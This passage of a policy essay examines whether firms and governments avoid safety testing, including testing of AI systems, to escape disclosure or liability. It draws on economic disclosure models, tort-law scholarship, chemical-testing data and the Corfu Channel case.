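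Whether an honest firm tests at all depends on a related condition. Write π(q) for its profit when buyers put the chance of a good product at q. If tests are cheap enough, the firm tests when

π(q) < q × π(1),

that is, when it earns less on its current reputation than it would expect to earn on average by letting a perfect test decide. The ministry trusted at 0.8 fails this condition, since it already has its partners' full trust.

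A leak, unlike an inspection, can only expose a result that exists. Dahm and colleagues consider a version of the model in which the agency looks only for hidden results, and most of their conclusions still hold. The main change is that when enforcement is strict enough to make firms honest, the chance of detection no longer affects testing, because there are no hidden results to find.

The confidence effect also means that, in this model, more inspection can require a higher fine, because a firm that escapes detection benefits from the trust that inspections create. In ordinary law enforcement, by contrast, a government can save money by catching fewer offenders and fining them more. In one of the paper's examples, a product is good with probability 0.2, and profits rise with the cube of buyers' trust, up to a maximum of 1. As the chance of detection goes from 0.5 to 0.8, the fine needed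 to keep the firm honest rises from about 0.037 to 0.043. By the same logic, a government that successfully hides a fault gains most when outsiders think such faults usually become public.

### When imperfect enforcement is best

Stricter enforcement makes reports more honest but leads to fewer tests, so the best policy may be a compromise. Dahm and colleagues illustrate this with a product that has a 40 percent chance of being good and a free test that gives a clear answer 60 percent of the time. A bad product would cause harm of 900 to one of the two customers and 1,400 to the other, who therefore needs more reassurance before buying. Welfare is the firm's profits plus the customers' gains, minus any harm and the cost of inspections.

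| Enforcement | Chance of detecting a harmful product | Fine | What the firm does | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | Tests and hides bad results | 480 |
| Light inspection | 0.09 | 5,000 | Tests and reports honestly | 439 |
| Moderate inspection | 0.34 | 990 | Tests and reports honestly | 505 |
| Heavy inspection | 0.63 | 300 | Doesn't test | 451 |

Light inspection with a huge fine makes the firm honest but achieves nothing, since neither customer would buy without proof of a good result. With moderate inspection, the less vulnerable customer will buy unless someone finds a problem, so honest reports of harm become useful. Heavy inspection reassures both customers, so the firm no longer has a reason to test.

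The best policy so far leaves nothing hidden, but that changes when Dahm and colleagues add a second market under the same rules. There, the firm earns slightly more from each sale, and the moderate fine is too small to stop it from hiding bad results. Raising the fine to 1,000 and the chance of detection to 0.36 would stop the hiding. But it would also reassure that firm's customer enough to buy without proof, so the firm would stop testing. Total welfare in the two markets would fall from 1,227 to 933, so tolerating some concealment is better here, even if the extra inspections are free.

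The example proves only that imperfect enforcement can be best. Its customers switch abruptly from refusing to buy to buying, which makes the disincentive to test unusually strong. Dahm and colleagues say that enforcement often improved welfare in the examples they explored, and they leave it to others to measure the disincentive in practice.

### Weak tests in place of no test

If a parliament penalizes the release of untested systems, a ministry can respond with a test that is unlikely to find anything. With a penalty worth 1 and an enforced duty to report, the ministry gets 9 if it doesn't test and 9.1 if it runs a perfect test, so the penalty seems to work. But a test that costs the same and catches only a fraction d of faults is worth

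10 − 0.5 − 0.2d × (10 − 8) = 9.5 − 0.4d,

because every fault it finds costs the ministry trust worth 10 and saves it only 8. The ministry does best with d at zero. It pays for a test that can't find anything and collects 9.5.

In the model of DeMarzo and colleagues, sellers may hide their results, and they choose weak tests for another reason. A seller only needs to distinguish himself from sellers who disclose nothing, so he gains nothing from a test that separates the good from the excellent. If simple tests are cheaper or more reliable, sellers will use pass/fail tests and set the pass mark at the price buyers would pay a seller who discloses nothing.

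Suppose machines are equally likely to be worth any amount from 0 to 100, and one test in nine gives no result. Sellers then choose a pass mark of 25. Two-ninths of sellers fail, with machines worth 12.5 on average, and one-ninth get no result, with machines worth 50 on average, so buyers pay a silent seller 25. A certificate shows only that a machine is worth more than 25. A regulator who wanted prices to follow true values as closely as possible would raise the pass mark to about 54. DeMarzo and colleagues therefore favour minimum standards for tests. They also find that sellers choose still easier tests when their payoffs are concave in the market price, as they might be for a risk-averse seller.

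Sellers in this model have some reason to avoid bad tests. Given two tests, they choose the one that is more accurate and less likely to fail, because buyers are suspicious of sellers who stay silent. This incentive disappears if the duty is enforced, or if buyers can always see which test a seller has chosen.

### When others can see that a test took place

Medicine makes tests visible through trial registries, which list clinical trials when they begin, and results databases, which record how they turned out. Drug companies have been selective about what they publish. A study by Turner and colleagues found that nearly all the antidepressant trials the US regulator considered positive had been published, but only 3 of the 36 it considered negative or questionable.

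Dahm, González and Porteiro (2009), in *Trials, Tricks and Transparency*, model what each tool does to a company's willingness to run trials.

| Rule | What outsiders learn | Effect on the number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary registry | Nothing new | None |
| Compulsory registry | Which trials took place, but not the bad results | Fewer |
| Compulsory registry with a voluntary results database | Which trials took place and all their results | Fewer |
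| Voluntary results database alone | All the results, if they read silence correctly | More |

Companies don't use a voluntary registry because it can only hurt them. A company that registers a trial and then publishes nothing looks as if it is hiding a bad result. It would look less suspicious if it hadn't registered, because it might not have run a trial. A compulsory registry prevents companies from publishing evidence from unregistered trials. This also lets a company prove that it hasn't run a trial, so its silence no longer counts against it. Companies then stop running trials altogether, even free ones, unless profits rise at an increasing rate with perceived quality.

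A results database has the opposite effect if there is no registry. Companies can use it to prove that a trial was inconclusive, so outsiders who expect trials assume that a company with no entry has had a bad result. This gives companies a stronger reason to run trials, but only if outsiders can predict when a company will run one. If they can't, Dahm and colleagues find that neither leaving companies alone nor combining a compulsory registry with a database is clearly better, though they lean towards the combination.

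For the ministry trusted at 0.8, a compulsory registry of perfect tests would have the same effect as a duty to report, because registering a test and then publishing no clean result would reveal that it had found a fault. A less reliable test would let the ministry hide faults. Suppose the test gives a clear answer three times in four and is otherwise inconclusive, and the ministry publishes only clean results. Half of the cases in which it publishes nothing then involve safe systems, so partners who see no result put the chance of safety at 0.5 and continue to trust it. The ministry can hide and repair every fault it finds, for a payoff of 10 + (0.2 × 0.75 × 8) − 0.5 = 10.7, compared with 9.1 for a perfect test and 10 for no test.

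Hidden testing can benefit the party it is hidden from. *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2022) models a company that can keep testing a product, at no cost, until a regulator decides whether to withdraw it. Both want a product withdrawn if it is certainly unsafe, but the regulator has the higher safety standard.

The ministry and a treaty partner could be in the same position. Suppose the partner will restrict a system unless the chance that it is safe is at least 0.6, while the ministry would accept 0.2. After the tests so far, both put the chance at exactly 0.6. Further tests would prove a safe system safe three-quarters of the time and a faulty system faulty half the time. Otherwise the result would be unclear, and the estimate would fall to 0.43. If the partner can see the results, the ministry stops testing now, because an unclear result would bring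 restrictions it considers unnecessary. If testing is hidden, the ministry continues, reports any proven fault and otherwise says nothing. The partner is better off too, because it hears about faults that nobody would have found if the ministry had stopped.

Herresthal models leaks by letting the regulator see the findings with some probability, whatever the company wants. With the numbers above, the ministry keeps testing if this probability is at most 0.5. If the ministry's standard were 0.1, so that it disagreed more with the partner, the limit would be 0.17. The partner does best at the limit, where it sees as much as possible without causing the ministry to stop. But if the ministry's standard were above 0.27, it would keep testing even if the partner were certain to see the findings, and hidden testing would only deprive the partner of information.

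### Where the models may fail between states

The enforcement, registry and test design models all assume that nobody can forge a good result. But a partner that distrusts a government may not believe its clean report, or may suspect that the government ran a second test and reported only the first. In that case, the government's main remaining reason to test is to find faults it can repair.

The risk of a leak can deter testing even if partners wouldn't believe good results, but only if they would believe a leaked bad one. A government may be able to dismiss a genuine leak as a forgery, which makes secret testing safer. A rival might also forge a leak about an untested system, so not testing gives less protection. The ministry's decision depends on how much testing adds to its risk of damaging exposure, which could be less than the chance of a leak suggests.

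Registries would probably work less well for states than for drug companies. A company that wants to advertise a result has to register the trial first, but a ministry that only wants to find and fix faults can test without registering, so its partners can't treat an empty register as proof that it hasn't tested. Fines are a problem too. In the 2018 model, an agency that discovers a harmful product also learns whether the firm knew about the harm, which Dahm and colleagues describe as the best case for monitoring. A foreign institute that finds a fault in an AI system usually can't see what the home government knew. If partners punish the government without knowing this, it gains less by not testing.

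These models also assume that only one party, apart from the enforcement agency, can choose to test the product. Suppose a foreign institute would find any unrepaired fault with probability 0.3, but only after release, too late to avoid the harm. The ministry trusted at 0.8 now expects only 9.4 if it doesn't test, because the institute may expose a fault that the ministry could have repaired. A secret test is still worth 11.1 − 2ℓ, so the ministry tests as long as ℓ is below 0.85, up from 0.55 without the institute. Outside testing therefore encourages this ministry to test, although it discouraged the one trusted at 0.4.

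Herresthal's result depends less on proof. Hidden testing can still benefit both sides if the company can only make claims it can't prove, because the regulator needs to believe the company only when it admits that a product is unsafe. But both sides benefit only if the company itself wants to withdraw unsafe products and is confident that the regulator will accept its silence. If the company isn't sure of this, it will publish any proof of safety it finds. Its silence then becomes suspicious, and it has the same reason to stop testing as it would if the regulator could see its tests. A government that answers to several partners with different standards can rarely be sure that all of them will accept its silence.

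## Do firms test less to avoid liability?

Firms have faced a version of the ministry's problem for decades. A person injured by a product can sue its maker, and the court can order the maker to hand over internal records, including safety test results. A firm that tests a product and finds a fault has therefore created evidence that could be used against it. If fear of this leads firms to test less, their behaviour gives the models some support, although a company facing a lawsuit is only roughly comparable to a state.

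*Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (Wagner, 1997) argues that firms do test less to avoid liability. Wagner is concerned with harm that takes years to appear, such as cancer from a chemical. To win damages in an American court, a victim needs scientific research showing that the product more likely than not caused her illness, and the manufacturer is often the only party likely to pay for it. Her case will probably fail without that research, whereas a manufacturer that does the research and finds a risk may give her the proof she needs. Wagner describes this as "immunity for ignorance" combined with a "penalty for knowledge".

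Her argument is weaker for immediate injuries, and for diseases so rare that doctors can trace them to one substance, because victims can often prove the cause without the manufacturer's help.

### How liability rules change the value of a test

How much a firm gains by not testing depends on what the court asks about its conduct. Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, compared several rules, and an example with invented numbers shows how they differ. Suppose a product has a 0.2 chance of a fault that will do harm worth 100. A test costs 2 and always finds the fault, which the firm can then repair for 30. Society is better off if the firm tests, because testing costs an average of 2 + (0.2 × 30) = 8, while not testing leads to average harm of 20. Repairing every product without a test isn't worthwhile, because it costs 30 to avoid an average harm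 of 20.

| What the court does | Firm's average cost if it tests | Firm's average cost if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the firm pay for all harm (strict liability) | 8 | 20 |
| Asks whether the firm took reasonable care, given what it knew | 8 | 0 |
| Asks whether the firm took reasonable care, given what it should have known | 8 | 20 |
| Makes the firm pay for all harm, but only one victim in four can prove the cause without the firm's own tests | 8 | 5 |

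Under strict liability, the firm's costs match society's, so it tests. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) summarizes Shavell's result that strict liability leads firms to acquire the right amount of information and take the right amount of care if they are risk-neutral.

Negligence law can discourage testing if courts look only at what the firm actually knew. A firm that hasn't tested its product knows only that there is a 0.2 chance of a fault. At those odds, a repair costing 30 isn't worthwhile, so the firm has taken reasonable care without one and pays nothing for any harm. A firm that has tested its product and found the fault has to repair it or pay for the harm. Even a free test would therefore leave the firm worse off by an average of 6, since it has a 0.2 chance of having to pay 30 for a repair. According to Wagner,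 Shavell concluded that under a rule like this a party may turn down information however cheap it is.

The doctrine of constructive knowledge removes this advantage, because courts treat a party as knowing what it would have known had it taken reasonable care. A careful firm would have run the test in the example, so the court treats the firm that skipped it as if it had known about the fault and not fixed it.

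Shavell also considered a harsher rule, "complete" negligence, under which a firm is negligent if it fails to become informed, whatever other precautions it took. This rule can lead to too much testing. Suppose a test costs 8 and finds only half of all faults. It prevents harm worth 10 on average but costs 11 including repairs, so a reasonable firm wouldn't run it. Under complete negligence the firm runs it anyway, because it pays 11 if it tests and 20 if it doesn't.

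Wagner's main objection to this line of theory, shown in the last row of the table, is that Shavell's favourable view of strict liability mistakenly assumes that victims can get evidence without the firm's research. If only one victim in four can prove the cause that way, not testing costs the firm 5 on average, and it won't test even if the test is free. If the test costs 2, the firm tests only if victims have more than a 40 percent chance of proving their case without its help. Polinsky and Shavell's finding that a duty to disclose doesn't reduce testing under strict liability also depends on victims being able to collect damages.

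Punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, can further discourage testing. Suppose the fault can't be repaired and withdrawing the product would cost the firm 120 in lost profit. Under strict liability, an untested firm sells the product and pays 20 on average. If courts triple the damages for firms that knowingly sell a faulty product, a firm that has found the fault would owe 300, so it withdraws the product instead. Testing now costs 2 + (0.2 × 120) = 26 on average, so the firm prefers not to test. Avoiding the test loses this advantage if courts also triple the damages for a firm that recklessly avoided finding out.

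Shavell (2008) writes in *Liability for accidents* that most firms face negligence rather than strict liability, which courts reserve mainly for especially dangerous activities. Firms' incentive to test therefore depends a good deal on whether courts treat them as having known what a test would have shown, and on whether victims can prove what caused the harm.

### When courts punish a failure to test

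American courts sometimes treat a failure to test as a wrong. In *Borel v. Fibreboard*, a 1973 asbestos case that Wagner discusses, a federal appeals court presumed that a manufacturer knows the science in its field. The court said the manufacturer must also test and inspect its product.

The duty to test goes much further than the duty to know the published research, because only the duty to test covers research that nobody has done yet. In 1984 a Utah court held that a drug company was responsible for what it could have learned from the scientific literature, as well as for what it actually knew. But if nobody has studied a chemical, a court can assume its maker has read everything published and still find that the maker didn't know of the danger.

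Courts have left the extent of a manufacturer's duty to test unclear. One lawyer reads a 1969 decision, *Nicklaus v. Hughes Tool*, to mean that a manufacturer breaches this duty if it runs almost no tests, skips a reasonable alternative test that would have revealed the defect, checks too small a sample, tests under unrealistic conditions, or tests less than the risks and costs justify. Realistic conditions include foreseeable misuse. An AI developer held to this standard would have trouble defending tests of a model as a plain chatbot if it expected customers to connect the model to other tools.

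The duty to test is easiest to enforce after a mechanical failure. Courts have applied it to a truck maker that missed a hidden flaw in a part, and to a company that never tested the walls of its tubing for heart catheters. A victim of a slow-developing disease still has to prove that the product caused it. She may be unable to prove this because the manufacturer broke its duty to test, in which case the manufacturer escapes liability.

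Thorough testing gives a firm only limited protection from liability. Some states excuse a manufacturer whose research was "state of the art", meaning it drew on all the knowledge available at the time. Other states have no such defence, and plaintiffs usually choose where to sue. If a court decides that the research fell slightly short of that standard, the firm loses the defence, and the plaintiff can use the firm's own adverse results against it.

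Destroying a bad test result is legally riskier for a firm than never obtaining it. Some courts shift the burden of proof to defendants who have lost or destroyed important records, requiring them to disprove both negligence and causation. Wagner takes this as a sign that judges dislike parties who benefit from missing evidence. The practice may also lead cautious firms to avoid creating such records.

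### The untested chemicals

Wagner's main evidence that firms choose ignorance is the small amount of research on chemicals. In 1984 the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, estimated how much toxicity information existed for seven groups of substances.

| Group | Substances | Share with no toxicity information |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs and their added ingredients | 1,815 | 25% |
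| Pesticides and their inert ingredients | 3,350 | 38% |
| Food additives | 8,627 | 46% |
| Cosmetic ingredients | 3,410 | 56% |
| Other chemicals, at least a million pounds a year | 12,860 | 78% |
| Other chemicals, under a million pounds a year | 13,911 | 76% |
| Other chemicals, output unknown | 21,752 | 82% |

Wagner considered these figures still largely accurate in 1997. About four-fifths of the 48,523 chemicals in the last three rows had no toxicity information. A third of the tests done on the chemicals the council sampled were inadequate and needed repeating.

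The table is better evidence for the effect of testing requirements than for the effect of liability. Drugs, pesticides and food additives generally need safety tests before a company may sell them, while most of the chemicals in the last three rows don't. Companies might have tested drugs more anyway, since people swallow them, but the gap in testing is large. Liability law applies to all seven groups and may have reduced testing in each, but the table can't show by how much.

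Chemicals produced in large quantities had no more tests than the rest, nor did the chemicals that the council's experts found more worrying. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that firms test wherever they might do the most harm. It is what we would expect if firms had little to lose by remaining ignorant, but that would also be the case if nobody ever sued them.

Wagner did a smaller study of 43 chemicals. She began with 109 for which the US Environmental Protection Agency seemed to have too little information to estimate toxicity, and dropped most of them because their names were hard to search for consistently. She then compared the number of safety studies on each chemical with the number of patents that mentioned it. A chemical typically had between ten and a thousand times as many patents as studies. Chemicals with more patents tended to have more epidemiological studies (the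 correlation was 0.6) but not more long-term animal studies (0.09). She could trace who wrote 195 of the studies of people, and 95 percent of those were by researchers at universities or research institutions.

She acknowledges that the sample isn't random, and choosing chemicals about which little was known made it likely that she would find little research. Patents are also a poor measure of what firms spend, because a patent may mention a chemical in passing. Manufacturers may have paid for some of the university studies. They may also have run tests without publishing the results, so a lack of published studies doesn't necessarily mean that they didn't test.

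The Toxic Substances Control Act's rules for new chemicals offer a better way to separate the two. A manufacturer has to notify the agency before making a new chemical and submit the results of any safety tests, but it doesn't generally have to run any. A congressional research office found in 1983 that only about 17 percent of the notices contained any information on long-term safety. If manufacturers obeyed the law, most of the other notices lacked this information because nobody had run the tests. A firm that submitted a worrying result risked a demand for further tests or restrictions on the product. One with nothing to submit would probably be left alone, since through 1983 the agency had required testing for only 4 percent of new chemicals.

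This is the closest parallel in Wagner's material to a treaty with a duty to report and no duty to test. Firms subject to such a duty often had no long-term results to report. But this doesn't show that the duty reduced testing, because there is no figure for how much they would have tested without it. Wagner concludes only that disclosure requirements don't encourage research on many of these products.

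### Why the missing tests don't prove the motive

Even a company that didn't care about lawsuits might leave its chemicals untested. By the mid-1990s, a full study of whether one chemical causes cancer cost $2 million to $4 million. Consumers mostly assume that products are safe, so a clean result does little to increase sales, and competitors who make the same chemical benefit from the result without paying for the study.

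Some companies may stay ignorant of a hazard without anyone having chosen to, because they fail to notice that nobody has tested. George Eads and Peter Reuter studied nine companies in the 1980s and found that responsibility for product design was split among many people, so managers could wrongly assume that someone else had checked for safety. Managers may also have moved to another job by the time a slow-acting hazard comes to light, according to other research that Wagner cites.

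Wagner claims only that the liability rules are partly responsible for the shortage of research. As far as she could tell, nobody had tried to measure how liability rules affect safety testing for slow-acting harms. Her figures show that the tests were missing, but the claim that firms skipped them to avoid liability comes from reasoning about incentives.

A direct measurement would compare similar firms under different rules. Comparing firms in different American states could show no difference even if liability had a strong effect everywhere. Only some states have the state-of-the-art defence, but a manufacturer that sells nationwide can be sued in any of them, so it has little reason to adjust its testing to the law of its home state. Studying how firms responded when the rule changed for the whole country, or for only one class of products, would be more informative.

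### Unwritten reports and missing audits

The evidence that lawyers discourage companies from writing things down is more direct. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, interviewed more than sixty lawyers, insurers, technical investigators and others who deal with computer breaches. American courts usually can't compel a client to reveal confidential communications with a lawyer, so companies have lawyers direct the investigation after a breach. To keep the findings out of court, the lawyers often tell investigators to leave out security recommendations or not to write a report at all.

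The interviews don't measure how common the practice is. They also concern investigations that did take place, often after it was clear that something had gone wrong, so they are evidence that firms write less down but not that firms look for fewer faults. That distinction may matter less for safety than for the law, because engineers who never receive written recommendations may not make the repairs, much as if there had been no investigation.

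Companies may also be selective about the faults they disclose. The Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for firms that find, promptly report and correct their own violations. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared these self-reported violations with those the agency found through ordinary enforcement. The self-reported ones tended to be minor, and more often concerned paperwork than emissions. Disclosure records don't show whether firms avoided looking for serious violations, found them and kept quiet, or fixed them early.

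Researchers used the regulator's list of antidepressant trials to find that companies had run trials but not published most of the bad results. Without such a list, outsiders can easily mistake unpublished tests for tests that were never run.

Even when testing is compulsory, it can be hard to tell whether firms are avoiding it. Under New York City's law on hiring algorithms, employers that use certain automated tools to select staff must obtain an independent audit for bias and post a summary online. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from only 18, fewer than 5 percent, and the required notices for job applicants from 13.

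The other 373 employers hadn't necessarily broken the law. The law covers only tools that play a large enough part in the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An employer with no audit on its website may use no such tool, may have decided its tool falls outside the law, may have had an audit and chosen not to post it, or may be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call such cases "null compliance" because a missing audit doesn't establish a violation.

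In nearly all the audits that employers posted, the tools scored above 0.8 on a standard measure of bias, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. American discrimination cases often use 0.8 as a rule of thumb, treating lower scores as suspicious. Employers with worse results may have kept them private or stopped using the tool, but the tools may also have been fair. Finding out would require a list of the employers that use covered tools and a list of the audits they commissioned.

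### Why many firms test heavily

Many firms test more than the law requires, so fear of liability does not always outweigh the benefits of testing. The worked example suggests that testing saves a firm money when it can repair a fault cheaply and would probably have to pay for the harm if it didn't. This is true of many ordinary accidents, where the injury is sudden and the product is plainly to blame. Such accidents also drive away customers, so the firm has a reason to prevent them even if nobody sues.

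Reputation gives less protection against slow harms, because customers may never connect an illness with a product they used decades earlier. Some firms say they test for these harms anyway. In 1981 the head of the chemical company Monsanto called it a leader in testing and said its need to test didn't depend on regulators. Wagner is doubtful, because Monsanto later objected to a rule requiring screening tests that the agency expected to cost between $200,000 and $328,000 per chemical. But a company can object to a government's choice of tests and still run its own. Eads and Reuter found that the commitment of senior management had the greatest influence on the amount and quality of a firm's safety research.

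Insurance can encourage or discourage testing. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that a firm under strict liability always gains from free information if it has no insurance, but may prefer not to know once it can buy insurance. Suppose that the test is free and that repairing the fault in the earlier example costs 95. Without insurance, testing is better because the firm then has a 0.2 chance of losing 95 rather than 100.

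With insurance, an untested firm can pay a fair premium of 20 and owe nothing more. If it tests first, it has a 0.8 chance of paying nothing and a 0.2 chance of paying 95 for the repair. Testing costs slightly less on average, at 19, but a cautious firm may prefer the certain 20. Bajtelsmit and Thistle call this gamble "classification risk" because the firm may learn that it belongs to the dangerous class. The same problem can arise under Shavell's complete negligence rule.

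A better insurance policy can solve this. In the example, an insurer could charge every firm 19 in advance and pay for the repair if a test found the fault. A firm that tested would then pay 19 for certain, which is less than 20. Bajtelsmit and Thistle prove that such a policy restores the incentive to become informed under strict liability. They found in earlier work that information is always valuable to a firm if insurers can't tell which firms have it, but may harm the firm if they can. In the disclosure models, too, testing is more attractive when outsiders can't observe it.

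All of this is theory, but there is evidence that insurance protects people from the direct cost of lawsuits. Research that Bajtelsmit and Thistle cite found only thirteen cases in twenty-five years in which outside company directors had paid damages themselves. Such protection makes people less afraid of creating evidence, but also less motivated to prevent accidents. Insurers can partly restore that motivation by raising premiums after a claim.

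### What liability may do to AI testing

AI developers could face the same incentives as chemical companies. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, warn that negligence law may discourage developers from investigating or documenting the risks of their models, because the records could later help a plaintiff. They infer this danger from the incentives and don't report any developer that has cut back its tests.

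Some features of AI make ignorance safer for a developer. If a criminal uses a model to steal someone's bank details, the victim may never find out that AI was involved, let alone which model. A developer also can't pay more than it owns. In the first worked example, a firm with total assets of 30 would lose only 6 on average by not testing, even under strict liability, so it wouldn't spend 8 on testing and repairs. The problem is greatest for catastrophes, which could do far more damage than any company could pay for.

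Other factors make it riskier for an AI developer not to test. Once a model is on sale, outsiders can often test it themselves, whereas few people harmed by a chemical can afford to test it. Courts also compare a defendant's conduct with industry practice. Several developers already check their models for dangerous abilities, so plaintiffs may use another developer's lack of tests as evidence of negligence. But van der Merwe and colleagues found little if any case law on companies that build general-purpose models.

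In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that thorough documentation lowers a responsible developer's liability. They cite a 1932 case in which a court held a tugboat's operators at fault for not carrying a working radio receiver, even though most tugboats didn't have one. A receiver was cheap compared with the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, AI developers couldn't excuse themselves by all agreeing not to run a cheap and useful test.

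Kierans and colleagues also cite research with judges, lawyers and insurers in the nuclear industry, which found that good records of how a company manages risk can greatly reduce its liability and make insurance easier to get. The two arguments about documentation are compatible because they concern different records. A record that a developer found and repaired a fault is useful to it in court, while a record that it found a fault and released the model anyway could hurt its defence. Before testing, a developer can't be sure which kind it will end up with, especially if nobody yet knows how to repair the faults it might find.

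Plaintiffs also need a way to get the records. The European Union considered a directive that would have let courts order providers of high-risk AI systems to disclose evidence. If a provider refused, the court would have presumed a breach of its duty of care unless the provider could show otherwise. The EU abandoned the proposal in 2025, and Kierans and colleagues say it is now unclear whether plaintiffs will have access to such documents. A rule like this penalizes providers for hiding records, but it deters them from staying ignorant only if another law requires them to create the records, or if courts treat missing records as a refusal to disclose.

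Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislatures could require developers to investigate and record risks, treat doing so as evidence of care, or impose strict liability for certain risks. A developer could meet the requirement, or get credit for investigating, with a weak test like the ministry's. Strict liability avoids arguments about what the developer knew, but it works only if victims can identify the model responsible and the developer can pay. In *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (2022), Wagner proposes making companies rigorously investigate what they have deliberately left unknown. She builds on Alexandra Lahav's idea of a "knowledge remedy", which would use liability law to produce the missing research on chemicals.

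The case that liability reduces testing by AI developers still rests on an argument about incentives. The chemical figures make it plausible, and the breach interviews show that lawyers can change what a company writes down. To measure the effect on AI testing, a researcher would need to know which tests developers had considered and rejected, and why. Developers may never write those reasons down, because a record that they skipped a test for fear of the result could be used as evidence against them.

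## Does not knowing protect a state?

A company that tests its product may have to hand the results to a plaintiff's lawyers. A state rarely faces that risk in a dispute with another state. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction. If one of them refuses to produce a document, the judges can formally note the refusal but can't seize it.

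The International Court of Justice has also been slow to hold such refusals against a government. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), it asked the United Kingdom for the naval orders behind a voyage along the Albanian coast. The United Kingdom pleaded naval secrecy, and the Court declined to conclude anything from this that the events themselves didn't support. In *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (2007), Bosnia asked twice for the full minutes of Serbia's Supreme Defence Council, parts of which Serbia had blacked out as military secrets. The Court turned down both requests, noting that Bosnia had plenty of other evidence. It said only that it had noted Bosnia's suggestion that the Court might draw its own conclusions.

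Such secrecy should make states test more than firms, because a state that can keep a bad result to itself has less to fear from obtaining one. Secrecy therefore encourages concealment rather than strategic ignorance. Other differences between states and firms have mixed effects.

| How a state differs from a firm | Effect on its reason not to test |
|---|---|
| No court has general power to compel its files | Weakens it, because a bad result is easier to hide |
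| It can classify results and prosecute leakers | Weakens it, for the same reason |
| Much of the harm falls on its own people | Weakens it, because finding a fault is worth more |
| Its legislature can question ministers | Strengthens it if members ask for results, weakens it if they ask why nobody tested |
| It depends on allies | Strengthens it if allies would react badly to a fault, weakens it if they expect proof of safety |
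| A later government may open the files | Strengthens it, if today's officials care about their reputations |
| Foreign intelligence may steal a result | Strengthens it |
| Foreign intelligence may find the fault independently | Weakens it, because not testing no longer keeps the fault secret |

The harm at home may be the most important of these. A company pays for harm only if victims can prove their case, but a country suffers the harm either way. Suppose a fault would do harm worth 30, two-thirds of it at home. A developer that expects to pay for a quarter of the harm would save 7.5 by finding the fault in time, while a government that cares about its citizens would save 20. In the worked example, a party under an enforced duty to report will test only if finding the fault saves it more than 12.5, so with the same trust at stake, the government would test and the developer wouldn't.

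Spying can reverse the decision. If a foreign service has a 30 percent chance of stealing the ministry's report, and an official has a separate 40 percent chance of leaking it, the chance of exposure is 1 − (0.7 × 0.6), or 58 percent. Either risk alone would leave a secret test worthwhile, but together they exceed the limit of 55 percent. However, a rival that steals the report might exploit a fault instead of publicizing it, in which case the ministry would keep its partners' trust but need to repair the fault quickly.

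A new government may keep its predecessor's secrets, because it inherits the state's legal liabilities along with its files. The wartime leadership in Belgrade had fallen by the time Bosnia wanted the minutes, and in 2001 its successors had told the International Court of Justice that their policies had fundamentally changed, but the passages stayed blacked out.

### Whose interests does ignorance serve?

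So far the ministry has stood for the whole state, but the people who decide whether to test have interests of their own. A minister may expect to leave office before a fault does any harm. Suppose she counts only a quarter of the harm that a test would avoid, 2 instead of 8, but would take all the blame if a fault became public. To her, a secret test is worth

10 + (0.2 × 2) − 0.5 − 2ℓ = 9.9 − 2ℓ,

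where ℓ is the chance of a leak. That is less than the 10 she gets by not testing, even if a leak is impossible. The state, which bears the full harm, is still better off with the test whenever ℓ is below 0.55.

An agency can be in the same position as the minister. If its job is to promote the country's AI industry as well as supervise it, a bad test result damages its own work, while an undiscovered fault harms hospitals, banks and the police. The head of the agency can also truthfully tell parliament that nobody warned her, which may save her career but doesn't protect the hospitals from the fault.

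Not knowing may do little to protect a state legally. In *Corfu Channel*, the International Court of Justice inferred what the Albanian government knew from what its coastguards could see, without asking which minister had heard about it. The case was about mines, so applying it to AI is an inference, but if courts did so, a government could not plead ignorance of a fault that engineers at its own testing institute had found.

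### When the law asks what a state knew

In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, in a channel that the British navy had swept and believed to be safe. Three weeks later, British minesweepers found twenty-two moored mines there. Britain couldn't prove who had laid them, so it argued instead that nobody could have laid them without Albania's knowledge.

The International Court of Justice refused to presume that a state knows about every unlawful act on its territory. Albania's control of the waters alone did not make it responsible for the explosions or shift the burden of proof. But the judges also said that a state can't answer a request for an explanation just by saying it doesn't know. Up to a point, it may have to describe what it did to find out. And because the injured state usually can't collect direct evidence on foreign territory, it may rely more freely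 on circumstantial evidence, provided the inferences leave no room for reasonable doubt.

Much of the circumstantial evidence concerned how closely Albania's coastguards watched the channel. They had fired towards British cruisers that May. Laying the mines would have taken at least two hours, and the nearest one was 500 metres from the shore. Experts sent by the Court to one of the lookout posts could see and hear a small, blacked-out ship pass on a moonless night. Albania had also protested against the British minesweeping without complaining about the minefield, and it had opened no inquiry. The judges held Albania responsible by eleven votes to five. Its lookouts had reported the warships almost two hours before the first explosion, but Albania had not warned the ships.

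A state could draw from this the awkward lesson that Britain would have had a weaker case if the coast had had no lookouts. Judge Zoričić, who dissented, objected that the experts had assumed normal lookouts and normal weather, though nobody knew what the weather had been or even the date on which the mines were laid.

Albania had breached its duty not to knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. By inference, the same duty could apply to a government that knows a group in its country is using an AI model to attack a neighbour's networks. The duty is harder to apply to a government that lets a company release a model with a dangerous ability, because the attack may start in a third country and the release itself may not violate anyone's rights. If the duty did apply, a testing institute might be used as evidence of what the government knew, as the lookouts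 were, because a government whose staff had studied a model's attacks would struggle to claim that it couldn't have recognized one.

Knowledge also matters when one state helps another to break the law. Article 16 of the 2001 articles on state responsibility, written by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, covers this case. A state is responsible for helping with a wrongful act if it knows the circumstances of the act and if the act would also be wrongful if the helping state committed it. According to the Nuhanovic Foundation's summary of the official commentary, the helping state must also intend its help to lead to the act. The help must contribute significantly to the act, but it needn't be essential.

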